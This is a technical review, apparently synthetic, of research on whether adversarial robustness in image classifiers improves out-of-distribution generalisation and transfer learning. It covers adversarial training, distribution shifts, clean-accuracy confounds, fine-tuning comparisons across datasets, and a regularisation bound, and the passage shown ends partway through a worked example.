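# Adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation: whether they are correlated, and what regularisation theory says about domain transfer

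## The two kinds of robustness and how transfer is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that learns from labelled photographs to label new ones. Its failures on new images fall into two broad groups, which researchers have mostly studied separately. In the first, an attacker makes the classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that a person sees no difference. A classifier that withstands such attacks has adversarial robustness. In the second, the photographs differ from those used in training because they come from another camera or hospital. A classifier that stays accurate on such photographs generalises out of distribution.

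Researchers disagree about whether adversarial robustness improves out-of-distribution generalisation. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to resist attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These classifiers often beat ordinary ones after retraining for a different task, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for such gains. They credited regularisation instead, meaning anything in training that narrows the set of functions a model can learn. The disagreement is partly factual, but much of it comes from the choice of measurements.

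### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning* gives a common example, in which an imperceptible change to a photograph of a pig leads an ImageNet classifier to label it "airliner" with very high confidence. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The attacker starts from an image x with correct label y and adds a change δ whose size is limited by ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the attack budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the change's size.

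A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, one per pixel and colour, and δ is a list of the same length. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value of any entry. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel a little, whereas an ℓ1 budget allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny one to many.

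Perturbation budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) records that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

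Ordinary training looks for parameters θ, the network's weights, that make the average loss L small, the loss being a number that grows as predictions get worse. Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst version of it that the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training distribution. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this min-max formula to describe attack and defence together. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training. A larger ε requires the model to be right throughout a larger neighbourhood of each training image.

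For a deep network the inner maximum has no practical exact solution, so trainers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the budget and finds, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. It takes a small step α that way, and if the step has left the allowed region, it moves to the nearest point inside. Then it repeats:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

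The symbol Π stands for moving the input back inside the perturbation budget. Taking only the sign of the gradient suits ℓ∞, because the ℓ∞ norm is the same whether one pixel or every pixel moves by the full amount. Under ℓ2, the best direction is the rescaled gradient, as *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) sets out for linear classifiers.

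Measured robust accuracy depends on the number of attack steps. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on seven-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. It scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Any published robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, since a better attack can only lower it, and it is hard to interpret without the norm, budget and attack used. Xu and colleagues tested robustness with twenty steps at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, half of what RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, so their results show robustness to fairly mild attacks.

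### With and without retraining on the target

"Generalising to new data" can mean two things. Out-of-distribution accuracy is a model's score on shifted data after training only on the source domain. Domain transfer is the model's score on the target domain after part of the model has been retrained on labelled data from that domain.

Salman and colleagues did the retraining in two ways. Fixed-feature transfer freezes the feature extractor (every layer but the last) and trains a new last layer (the head) on the target data. Full-network transfer starts from the trained network and updates every layer, which takes more compute and typically scores higher.

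A method can help on one of these procedures and hurt on the other. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) retrained good pretrained networks on a new dataset, then tested them on fresh data from the same distribution and on shifted data. Averaged over ten shifts, updating the whole network instead of only the head raised accuracy on data from the same distribution from 83% to 85%, but lowered accuracy on shifted data from 66% to 59%.

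Their explanation, which they prove for a two-layer linear network, is that retraining changes features only along directions present in the new training data. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the old features that inputs in other directions still get. Fitting the head first and then retraining the whole network largely fixed the problem, and accuracy on shifted data was 10 points higher than with full-network retraining alone.

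Two studies of robust models can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct. Suppose adversarial training produces features that suit many tasks, but a last layer that misclassifies shifted ImageNet photographs. The robust model will then do better in a study that replaces the last layer, but not in one that tests the model unchanged.

### Kinds of shift

The simplest shift is a change in how the same things look. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each. A new camera has a similar effect. In iWildCam, a wildlife dataset used in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), the test photographs come from camera traps absent from training, with different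 angles, lighting and backgrounds.

Corruption robustness is easy to confuse with adversarial robustness because both involve altered pixels, but Hendrycks and Dietterich define them differently. Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy on c(x) over a set of corruptions c chosen without regard to the classifier. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains after the worst small change tailored to that classifier. A fogged image also lies far outside the usual perturbation budgets, so the min-max formula does not directly cover it.

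A distribution shift can also break a correlation that holds in the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background in training, and the backgrounds are split evenly in the test set.

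The bird is the core feature here because it determines the label, and the background is a spurious feature that only correlates with the label. An ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% accuracy on test data with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training data, and 60.0% on the combination where it did worst.

The remaining kind of shift is a new task with new labels. A classifier with outputs for ImageNet's 1,000 categories cannot distinguish aircraft models until someone trains a new head. Studies without retraining therefore do not test this kind of shift, but it makes up most of what Salman and colleagues measured on 12 target datasets, which include aircraft, cars and flowers.

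*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) formally defines two kinds of shift, which correspond to changed appearance and broken correlations. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only the training or only the test environment, while correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels. Both definitions assume a fixed labelling rule, so they don't cover new tasks. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to the older idea of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. Real datasets can mix diversity and correlation shift. Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set whose images look virtually the same to a person.

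### Weight decay and the Jacobian penalty

Xu and colleagues base their argument on regularisation and use two regularisers repeatedly. One is weight decay, which adds the term λ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared weights times a strength λ, to the training loss. Training then favours small weights unless large ones reduce the original loss by more than they increase this term. The default λ for ResNet-50, a standard image network, is 0.0001.

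The Jacobian penalty acts on the function the network computes. A small change δ to the input x changes the outputs f(x) by roughly J(x)δ, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives ∂f_c/∂x_i of each output with respect to each input value. Large entries mean that small changes to the input change the outputs a lot. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) adds (λ/2)‖J(x)‖² to the loss, averaged over the training batch, where ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In a linear model the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so the penalty is the same as weight decay.

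In one small test on a deep network, the regulariser that shrank the Jacobian most was not the one that helped most on new data. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The size of its Jacobian was 32.9 with no penalty, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with a Jacobian penalty, and test accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.2% in all three cases. They then tested the same networks, without retraining, on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 80.4% with no penalty, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 83.3% with weight decay.

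Xu and colleagues apply both penalties only to the feature extractor, because fixed-feature transfer discards the last layer. Their theory concerns the set of feature extractors that training can reach, and they argue that adversarial training shrinks that set under certain conditions.

Regularisation does not help against every shift. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the regularisation strength λ from 0.0001 to 1.0, and worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. When they kept the strong penalty but trained to minimise the loss on the worst-off group, worst-group accuracy was 84.6%.

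### Clean accuracy as a confounder

Robust models usually have lower clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images from the training distribution) than ordinary models, so a comparison between the two also reflects this difference. Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. The average loss in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Only two robust models were more accurate than their match, each by about 0.4 points. About half the matches are approximate, but the exact ones alone still give average losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points.

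*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem to show how such a loss can be unavoidable. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each shifted towards the label by an amount η that is small compared with their noise. A classifier that averages these weak features is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can reverse all the shifts at once, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to below 1%. A robust classifier has to rely on the single strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

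The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training examples, most visibly on MNIST, but that the benefit fades and then reverses as the training set grows.

Clean accuracy also predicts accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted accuracy on the training distribution against accuracy on shifted data, on axes that stretch both ends of the percentage scale. A straight line accounted for over 99% of the variation for CIFAR-10 models on four other collections of similar images, and for ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2.

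The pattern weakened under added Gaussian noise. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset whose test images come from a hospital not seen in training, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%. But where the pattern holds, a model that loses eight points of accuracy on in-distribution data will usually lose accuracy on the shifted data too, whatever effect its robustness has.

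The problem remains after retraining on the target. Salman and colleagues trained six architectures both ordinarily and adversarially at ε = 3, then transferred them from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among the robust models and 79% among the ordinary ones. They hypothesise that accuracy and robustness have "counteracting yet separate effects" on transfer, each helping when the other stays fixed. Six models per group is thin support for that hypothesis, but the results do show why comparing one robust model with one ordinary model, without adjusting for accuracy, is weak evidence about whether robustness helps transfer.

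Xu and colleagues tried to correct for clean accuracy with a relative score. It takes a model's target accuracy minus its source accuracy, then subtracts the same difference for an ordinarily trained model. This can overcorrect when source accuracy falls sharply. In the experiment by Salman and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the weakest architecture from 60.97% to 41.03%, while its CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer rose from 95.55% to 95.99%. The absolute gain is 0.44 points, but the relative score is 20.4, nearly all of it from the drop in ImageNet accuracy. Xu and colleagues use the relative score for their main results and put absolute accuracies in an appendix, so when they report that a regulariser improves transfer, the model may be no more accurate on the target.

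## Comparisons of pretrained image classifiers after fine-tuning

The two 2020 studies that started the debate both measured absolute accuracy on the target, and robust networks did well by that measure. Salman and colleagues ran the broader study. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide on ImageNet. They trained each network once ordinarily and once adversarially at each of nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, with the same training schedule and weight decay throughout. They then transferred the networks to 12 smaller datasets, ranging from Flowers, with 2,040 training images, to Food-101, with 75,750.

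### Twelve target datasets

The table gives the accuracy (%) of the best ordinary and the best robust network on each target, averaged over ten retraining runs.

| Target | Frozen features, ordinary | Frozen features, robust | Full retraining, ordinary | Full retraining, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Birdsnap | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
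| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Textures (DTD) | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Food-101 | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |

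With frozen features, the robust network was ahead on all 12 datasets. It led by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but its median lead was 2.7 points, and it led by less than a quarter of a point on DTD, Flowers and Pets.

Retraining the whole network on the target data, including its features, cut the robust networks' average lead over ordinary ones from 5.2 points to 0.75. The differences on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets were not statistically significant, and the ordinary network scored slightly higher on Flowers and Pets.

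In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) took models that other researchers had made robust on ImageNet and fully fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The models did not keep their robustness.

Salman and colleagues also used their ResNet-50s as starting points for systems that locate or outline objects. The best robust network beat the ordinary one on every task. The ordinary network was a weak baseline, though, because the detection software's default settings suit the original ResNet-50 weights, which are slightly different. A detector that started from those original weights scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust one on COCO, the larger of the two detection datasets.

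### One best network out of 36

For each dataset, Salman and colleagues chose the best robust network from 36 candidates (four architectures at nine budgets) and the best ordinary network from four. They chose the networks using one set of random seeds and scored them using another, so a lucky retraining run can't explain the gain. Luck in pretraining could still contribute, because every retraining run for a given candidate starts from the same ImageNet network.

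This probably matters for one case in their detailed results. With frozen features, the widest ordinary network scored 79.81% on CIFAR-10, and the same architecture trained at ε = 0.01 scored 89.90%. On CIFAR-100 the accuracy rose from 57.68% to 72.88%. An ℓ2 budget of 0.01 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by about two and a half steps on the 0–255 scale, if nothing else changes. Training against so weak an attacker should barely change a network, and the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the network half as wide only went from 81.31% to 80.98%. Something peculiar to the widest ordinary network, such as a poor training run, is a likelier cause of the large gains than adversarial training.

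Excluding the widest network from both the robust and ordinary groups cuts the robust lead on Food-101 from about 3.5 points to 0.15 and puts the ordinary networks ahead by 0.75 on SUN397. Robust networks still lead by 3.1 points on Aircraft and 2.7 on Cars, and their CIFAR leads hardly change, at 14 and 20 points. The CIFAR leads also grow smoothly with the perturbation budget ε. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 79.6% under ordinary training to 85.4% at ε = 0.1, 91.1% at ε = 0.5 and 94.8% at ε = 3, a pattern that a single bad network cannot produce.

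The same network also weakens Salman and colleagues' claim that robust networks keep transferring better as they get wider, while ordinary networks level off or get worse. On CIFAR-10, the three ordinary ResNet-50s scored 79.6%, 81.3% and 79.8% from narrowest to widest, so the decline comes entirely from the widest one.

The other gap in the design is that the study tested nine strengths of adversarial training but kept weight decay at 0.0001 throughout. Testing nine strengths of weight decay might also have produced a network that transferred better than the default. The study therefore shows only that tuned adversarial training transfers better than untuned ordinary training. Xu and colleagues' later explanation, that regularisation improves transfer, fits that result just as well.

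### Robustness against ImageNet accuracy

If robustness and accuracy have opposing effects on transfer, as Salman and colleagues hypothesise, each dataset should have a best intermediate budget, past which the lost accuracy hurts transfer more than the extra robustness helps. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% at ε = 0.25, 70.4% at ε = 1 and 62.8% at ε = 3.

On CIFAR-10, ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer more closely among six architectures trained at ε = 3 than among the same six trained ordinarily, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.97 against 0.79. The pattern held less well on six more datasets. The robust group had the higher R² only on CIFAR-100 (0.97 against 0.82) and, barely, on Caltech-256 (0.99 against 0.98). It had the lower R² on Caltech-101, Cars, Flowers and Pets. One small architecture, MNASNet, distorts the Flowers figure because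 its robust version scored 27% there, while the other five robust networks all scored above 91%. More accurate robust networks generally transfer better than less accurate ones, but outside CIFAR there is little sign that accuracy predicts transfer more tightly once robustness is fixed.

These six architectures, which don't include ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, also show how far the main result extends when the perturbation budget isn't tuned to the dataset. With full retraining, adversarial pretraining improved performance for all six on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but reduced it for all six on Caltech-256, Cars, Flowers and Pets, and for five of the six on Caltech-101.

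### Image resolution

The best budget was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how fine the distinctions between classes are. In their toy example, the label is determined by a single pixel, which is 0 for one class and δ for the other. An ordinary network can separate the classes however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore changes of size up to ε cannot do so if δ is smaller than ε. Telling two aircraft models apart may depend on similarly faint details.

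Resolution affects how faint those details are. These ImageNet networks take 224×224 images, so a 32×32 CIFAR image has to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. Each original pixel becomes a block of roughly 49 pixels, so a change to it is repeated about 49 times and its ℓ2 length grows by a factor of about √49 = 7. A budget of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to roughly 0.43 on the original. Large differences between CIFAR classes remain under a budget that would wipe out the small differences in a sharp photograph.

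To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32×32, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer. The curves of accuracy against ε, which had differed from dataset to dataset, now looked much like the CIFAR curves. For ResNet-50 with frozen features, ε = 3 was best on nine of the 12 datasets.

Shrinking the images often reversed the ranking of ordinary and robust networks. On Caltech-101, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 88.95% at full resolution and the robust ε = 3 version 87.43%, but on shrunken images they scored 56.55% and 78.86%. On Cars, the ordinary network's score fell from 44.52% to 13.16%, and the robust network's from 40.34% to 24.19%. Full retraining again narrowed the differences. The best robust ResNet-50 then beat the ordinary one by 4.4 points on the shrunken Caltech-101 and by 0.3 points on the shrunken Food-101.

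This experiment is the most informative in the study because it changes one property of the target and keeps the task fixed. It suggests that the very large gains on CIFAR come more from the blurriness of its images than from their subject matter. An ordinary ImageNet network has learned to use fine detail, which enlarged CIFAR images lack. Adversarial training discourages reliance on faint detail, so the network loses less when that detail is missing. If this explanation is right, other ways of hiding detail during training that need less computation could also work. Xu and colleagues later tried blur and rescaling as substitutes for adversarial training.

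Salman and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, because resolution is only a rough proxy for how fine the differences between classes are. The evidence also doesn't support shrinking images, since every shrunken version of a high-resolution dataset gave lower accuracy than the original.

### Scarce target data

The other 2020 study, *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues), used only low-resolution target datasets. It started from four ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. One was trained normally and had 76.13% ImageNet accuracy. The other three were trained against 20-step attacks, with perturbations limited to 3 in ℓ2, 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 8/255 in ℓ∞, and their accuracies were 57.90%, 62.42% and 47.91% respectively. The targets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and three sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten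 digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

For each target, they drew random subsets of 100 to 25,600 training images, doubling the size each time, and also used the full set. They retrained the last layer together with zero, one, three or nine blocks of three layers each, and repeated the runs with different seeds, for a total of 14,400 retrained models. They always used ordinary, not adversarial, training on the target. Retraining three blocks worked best overall, and the ℓ2 network usually transferred best, so the figures below compare it with the ordinary network when three blocks are retrained.

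The robust network's lead was largest when there were few target images. It scored 62.0% against the ordinary network's 37.3% with 400 SVHN images, and 51.8% against 34.3% with 100 KMNIST images. The lead on CIFAR-10 was smaller, 3.4 points with 100 images and 4.0 with 1,600. On the complete datasets the lead nearly disappeared, with scores of 95.9% against 95.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% against 78.5% on CIFAR-100 and 96.0% against 95.3% on SVHN. Each of these complete-dataset scores comes from a single run, so differences of half a point mean little.

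The scarce-data result is more useful than the small gains on full datasets, because people most need pretraining when they have little data. On the full SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST datasets, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch beat every pretrained network. With only 400 SVHN images, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 19.4% accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, the network trained with the strongest ℓ∞ budget, 8/255, beat the ordinary network when fine-tuned on 1,600 images or the next few smaller sizes, but did worse with 3,200 or more. On the full dataset it scored 76.1%, against 78.5% for the ordinary network. This fits the idea of two opposing effects, because the 8/255 network had also lost the most ImageNet accuracy.

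An earlier study by Shafahi and colleagues had pointed the other way. According to Utrera and colleagues, it found that a network robust to ℓ∞ changes of 5/255 did worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than an ordinary one. Utrera and colleagues respond that their ℓ2 network transfers better than the ordinary one. The choice of norm probably does not explain the whole disagreement, because Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50s at ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and both beat the ordinary network on both CIFAR datasets, with frozen features and with full retraining. Details of the retraining procedure may account for some of it.

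Utrera and colleagues also tested a simpler regulariser by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with random Gaussian noise, limited to the same ℓ2 length of 3 as the attacks. This network transferred better than the ordinary one but worse than the adversarially trained ones. Training with a one-step attack worked nearly as well as training with a 20-step attack. These results are evidence that the direction of the change matters, not only that the inputs vary.

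Random noise is weaker than an attack of the same length. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, a random change of length 3 alters each value by about two steps out of 255, mostly in directions that don't affect the prediction. The noise-trained network kept 74.0% accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the one-step network fell to 60.3%, so the noise constrained training far less. A fair comparison would raise the noise until the two networks lost similar amounts of accuracy.

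Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) report in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* that pretraining on noise can produce robust features without any attacks. They froze a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, and trained a small head on its features. One head correctly classified 72% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 49% of images altered by a 20-step attack. An ordinarily fine-tuned vision transformer scored 97.9% on the unaltered images and 0.3% on the altered ones.

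Some of the robustness figures conflict, so they should be treated with caution. One head scored 44% against an attack called APGD and 56% against AutoAttack, but AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy against it should be no higher. Clean accuracy was at most 88%, which shows that robust features are not automatically good for the task.

### Shape, texture and human-like features

Utrera and colleagues attribute the better transfer of robust features to a preference for shape over texture. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, while people mostly recognise objects by shape. The test uses Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of various artworks, which scrambles texture but keeps outlines. Without retraining, the robust network classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the ordinary one 11.4%. After retraining on them, the scores were 64.2% and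 36.1%. The robust network was also more accurate on copies of Caltech-101 that had lost their fine detail, scoring 83.7% against 79.1% at 32×32 pixels and 85.3% against 80.7% after a filter removed the highest frequencies.

These results show that robust networks depend less on texture, but not that this is why they transfer better. Salman and colleagues also transferred networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which learn to disregard texture directly, to the standard targets. The adversarially trained networks did better on every dataset they considered. Ignoring texture is therefore not enough to match adversarial training, although repainting the training images may also remove colour and surface cues that some targets need.

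A related explanation is that robust networks represent images more as people do. Utrera and colleagues tested this with influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on one test image would change if a given training image counted slightly more. They retrained a robust network and an ordinary one on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, then found the most influential training image for each test image. That image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% of the time for the ordinary one. The networks' accuracy differed by only about four percentage points, so accuracy alone does not explain the difference.

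The two networks do use their training data differently, but a network could group images by class in this way without grouping them as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) disputes the broader idea that robustness brings human-like categories, as its title indicates. It draws on four robust ImageNet classifiers (two convolutional networks and two transformers) and evaluates 17 more. If it is right, human-likeness is a doubtful explanation for the gains of 2020, and the resolution result does not need that explanation.

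### Newer architectures

Both 2020 studies used convolutional networks, and since then many designers have moved to transformers or to redesigned convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the most extensive recent comparison, covers 40 pretrained networks, five of them adversarially pretrained, and six target datasets with few training images. Fine-tuning was also adversarial, and the score added up accuracy on unaltered images, on images with common corruptions and on three kinds of attack. A network could therefore score well by staying robust, whatever its accuracy on unaltered images.

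The results vary with the retraining method much as they did in 2020. Networks with robust pretraining took the first three places both when their features were frozen and when the whole network was retrained for only five passes through the data. After 50 passes, the best of them ranked ninth out of 80 combinations of network and training loss. A ConvNeXt with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection with about 22,000 categories, ranked first.

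The frozen-feature win came in the lower-scoring setting, since the best score after full retraining was 53% higher. The ninth place may be partly due to the amount of pretraining data, because all five robust networks were pretrained only on the 1,000-category ImageNet.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, had reported a similar benefit for limited retraining. When the starting network was robust, training only a new last layer beat full retraining on some datasets. Ordinary networks stayed much less robust when only a few parameters were retrained, even with adversarial training on the target. The goal in both studies was a robust final network, though, which favours a robust start more than the 2020 question about clean accuracy did.

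Even there, the size of the advantage can depend on the retraining recipe. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and robust versions of several architectures after adversarial retraining at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On Aircraft, an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 7.6% clean accuracy, compared with 78.3% for a robust one. Early in retraining, the attacks kept the ordinary networks from learning the new task. An ordinary Swin, a transformer, needed more than 30 of the 50 training passes to exceed 5% accuracy on Aircraft.

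Ngnawé and colleagues then changed only the schedule. They trained without an attack for the first 12 passes, raised the attack budget steadily until pass 37, and then held it at 4/255. The ordinary ConvNeXt now reached 78.4% on Aircraft and the robust one 80.2%. The ordinary ConvNeXt led by 88.9% to 88.4% on Cars and by 89.4% to 87.9% on Caltech-256. On Aircraft, the older ResNet-50 still did better with the robust start, scoring 66.5% against 53.1% with the ordinary one.

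Robust pretraining kept a clearer advantage in robustness. On Aircraft with the new schedule, the robust ConvNeXt withstood attacks on 49.7% of images, compared with 38.0% for the ordinary one.

Evidence from newer architectures supports a narrower advantage for robust pretraining than the titles of the 2020 papers suggest. Robust pretraining still helps when retraining is short or limited to the last layer, and when the final network has to resist attacks. After long retraining, ordinary networks with more pretraining data or a better schedule often catch up in clean accuracy.

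None of these studies repeats the 2020 test, which used ordinary retraining and measured only clean accuracy. Robust networks have improved a lot since then. The robust ConvNeXt-L in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* has a clean ImageNet accuracy of 78.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The robust ResNet-50s of 2020 reached 62% to 64% at that budget, and the ordinary ones reached about 76%. If lost accuracy held the 2020 robust networks back on sharp, fine-grained datasets, the newer ones should do better there. Testing that would require an ordinary ConvNeXt-L with the same pretraining data and equally careful tuning.

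## Theory: a bound on transfer loss that tightens with regularisation

Xu and colleagues support their regularisation explanation with a theorem and an example in which robustness has nothing to do with transfer. The theorem gives an upper bound on how much worse a model does on the target than on the source, and this bound can only fall as regularisation shrinks the set of feature extractors that training can reach. The proof is short and correct, but the loss does not have to fall when the bound does.

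### An example in which attacks leave the data

Most grids of pixel values look like static, so photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. The toy example takes this to an extreme by placing all inputs on a surface with no thickness, so even the smallest ball around an input contains points off the surface. The source and target domains have the same inputs and differ only in the correct answers, y_S(x) and y_T(x). The loss on each domain is the average distance between the model's output and the correct answer. For simplicity, the example has no retraining.

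Both losses depend only on the model's outputs on the surface, where all training and test examples lie. An attacker can move an input off the surface, so the model's outputs there affect its robustness but neither loss. Outputs that vary sharply off the surface make the model easier to attack than steady ones. In this sense, Xu and colleagues call robustness neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. A model can transfer well without being robust, and a gain in robustness need not improve transfer.

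The example proves only that such models exist. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that training can produce them. They train the first layer of a two-layer network on data that lie in a flat subspace, like a plane in a room. Each neuron's weights have a part along the subspace and a part at right angles to it. The data have no component at right angles, so gradient descent leaves that part of the weights at its random starting values.

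The network therefore stays sensitive in directions that don't occur in the data. With high probability, the slope of its output in those directions is at least √(kℓ/2md), where k of the m neurons are active and ℓ of the d input directions lie off the subspace. If half the neurons are active and half the directions lie off the subspace, the slope is at least 0.35, however large d is. A typical input has length about √d, and the outputs for the least certain training examples grow much more slowly with d. Melamed and colleagues prove that a change that is small relative to the input can flip the predicted label if ℓ is large enough compared with the number of neurons.

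They also show that a large enough L2 penalty on the weights makes the network more robust to perturbations off the subspace. The training data do not affect the weight components at right angles to the subspace, so only the penalty acts on them, shrinking them. If the target data lie in the same subspace, this shrinkage improves robustness but not transfer.

The toy example assumes that source and target have identical inputs, so it covers changed labels but not changed appearance. A new camera or a blurred lens can move photographs off the source surface, and the model's outputs there then determine its target loss. Real images are also only roughly confined to a thin region. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variation, which leaves 5% spread over the others.

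### Proposition 2.1 in single numbers

Xu and colleagues regularise the model by capping the size of its outputs. Training finds the lowest source loss among models whose outputs have an average norm of at most c, so a smaller c means stronger regularisation. If the correct source answers are too large for the cap, one optimal solution is to scale them all down by the same factor until they fit.

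Suppose there is one input, outputs are single numbers, and the correct source answer is 4. The model outputs 4 if the cap allows it and c otherwise. The table gives the results for two possible targets, with correct answers 1 and 6. Each difference is the target loss minus the source loss.

| Cap c | Output | Source loss | Target loss (answer 1) | Difference | Target loss (answer 6) | Difference |
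|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 6 | 2 |

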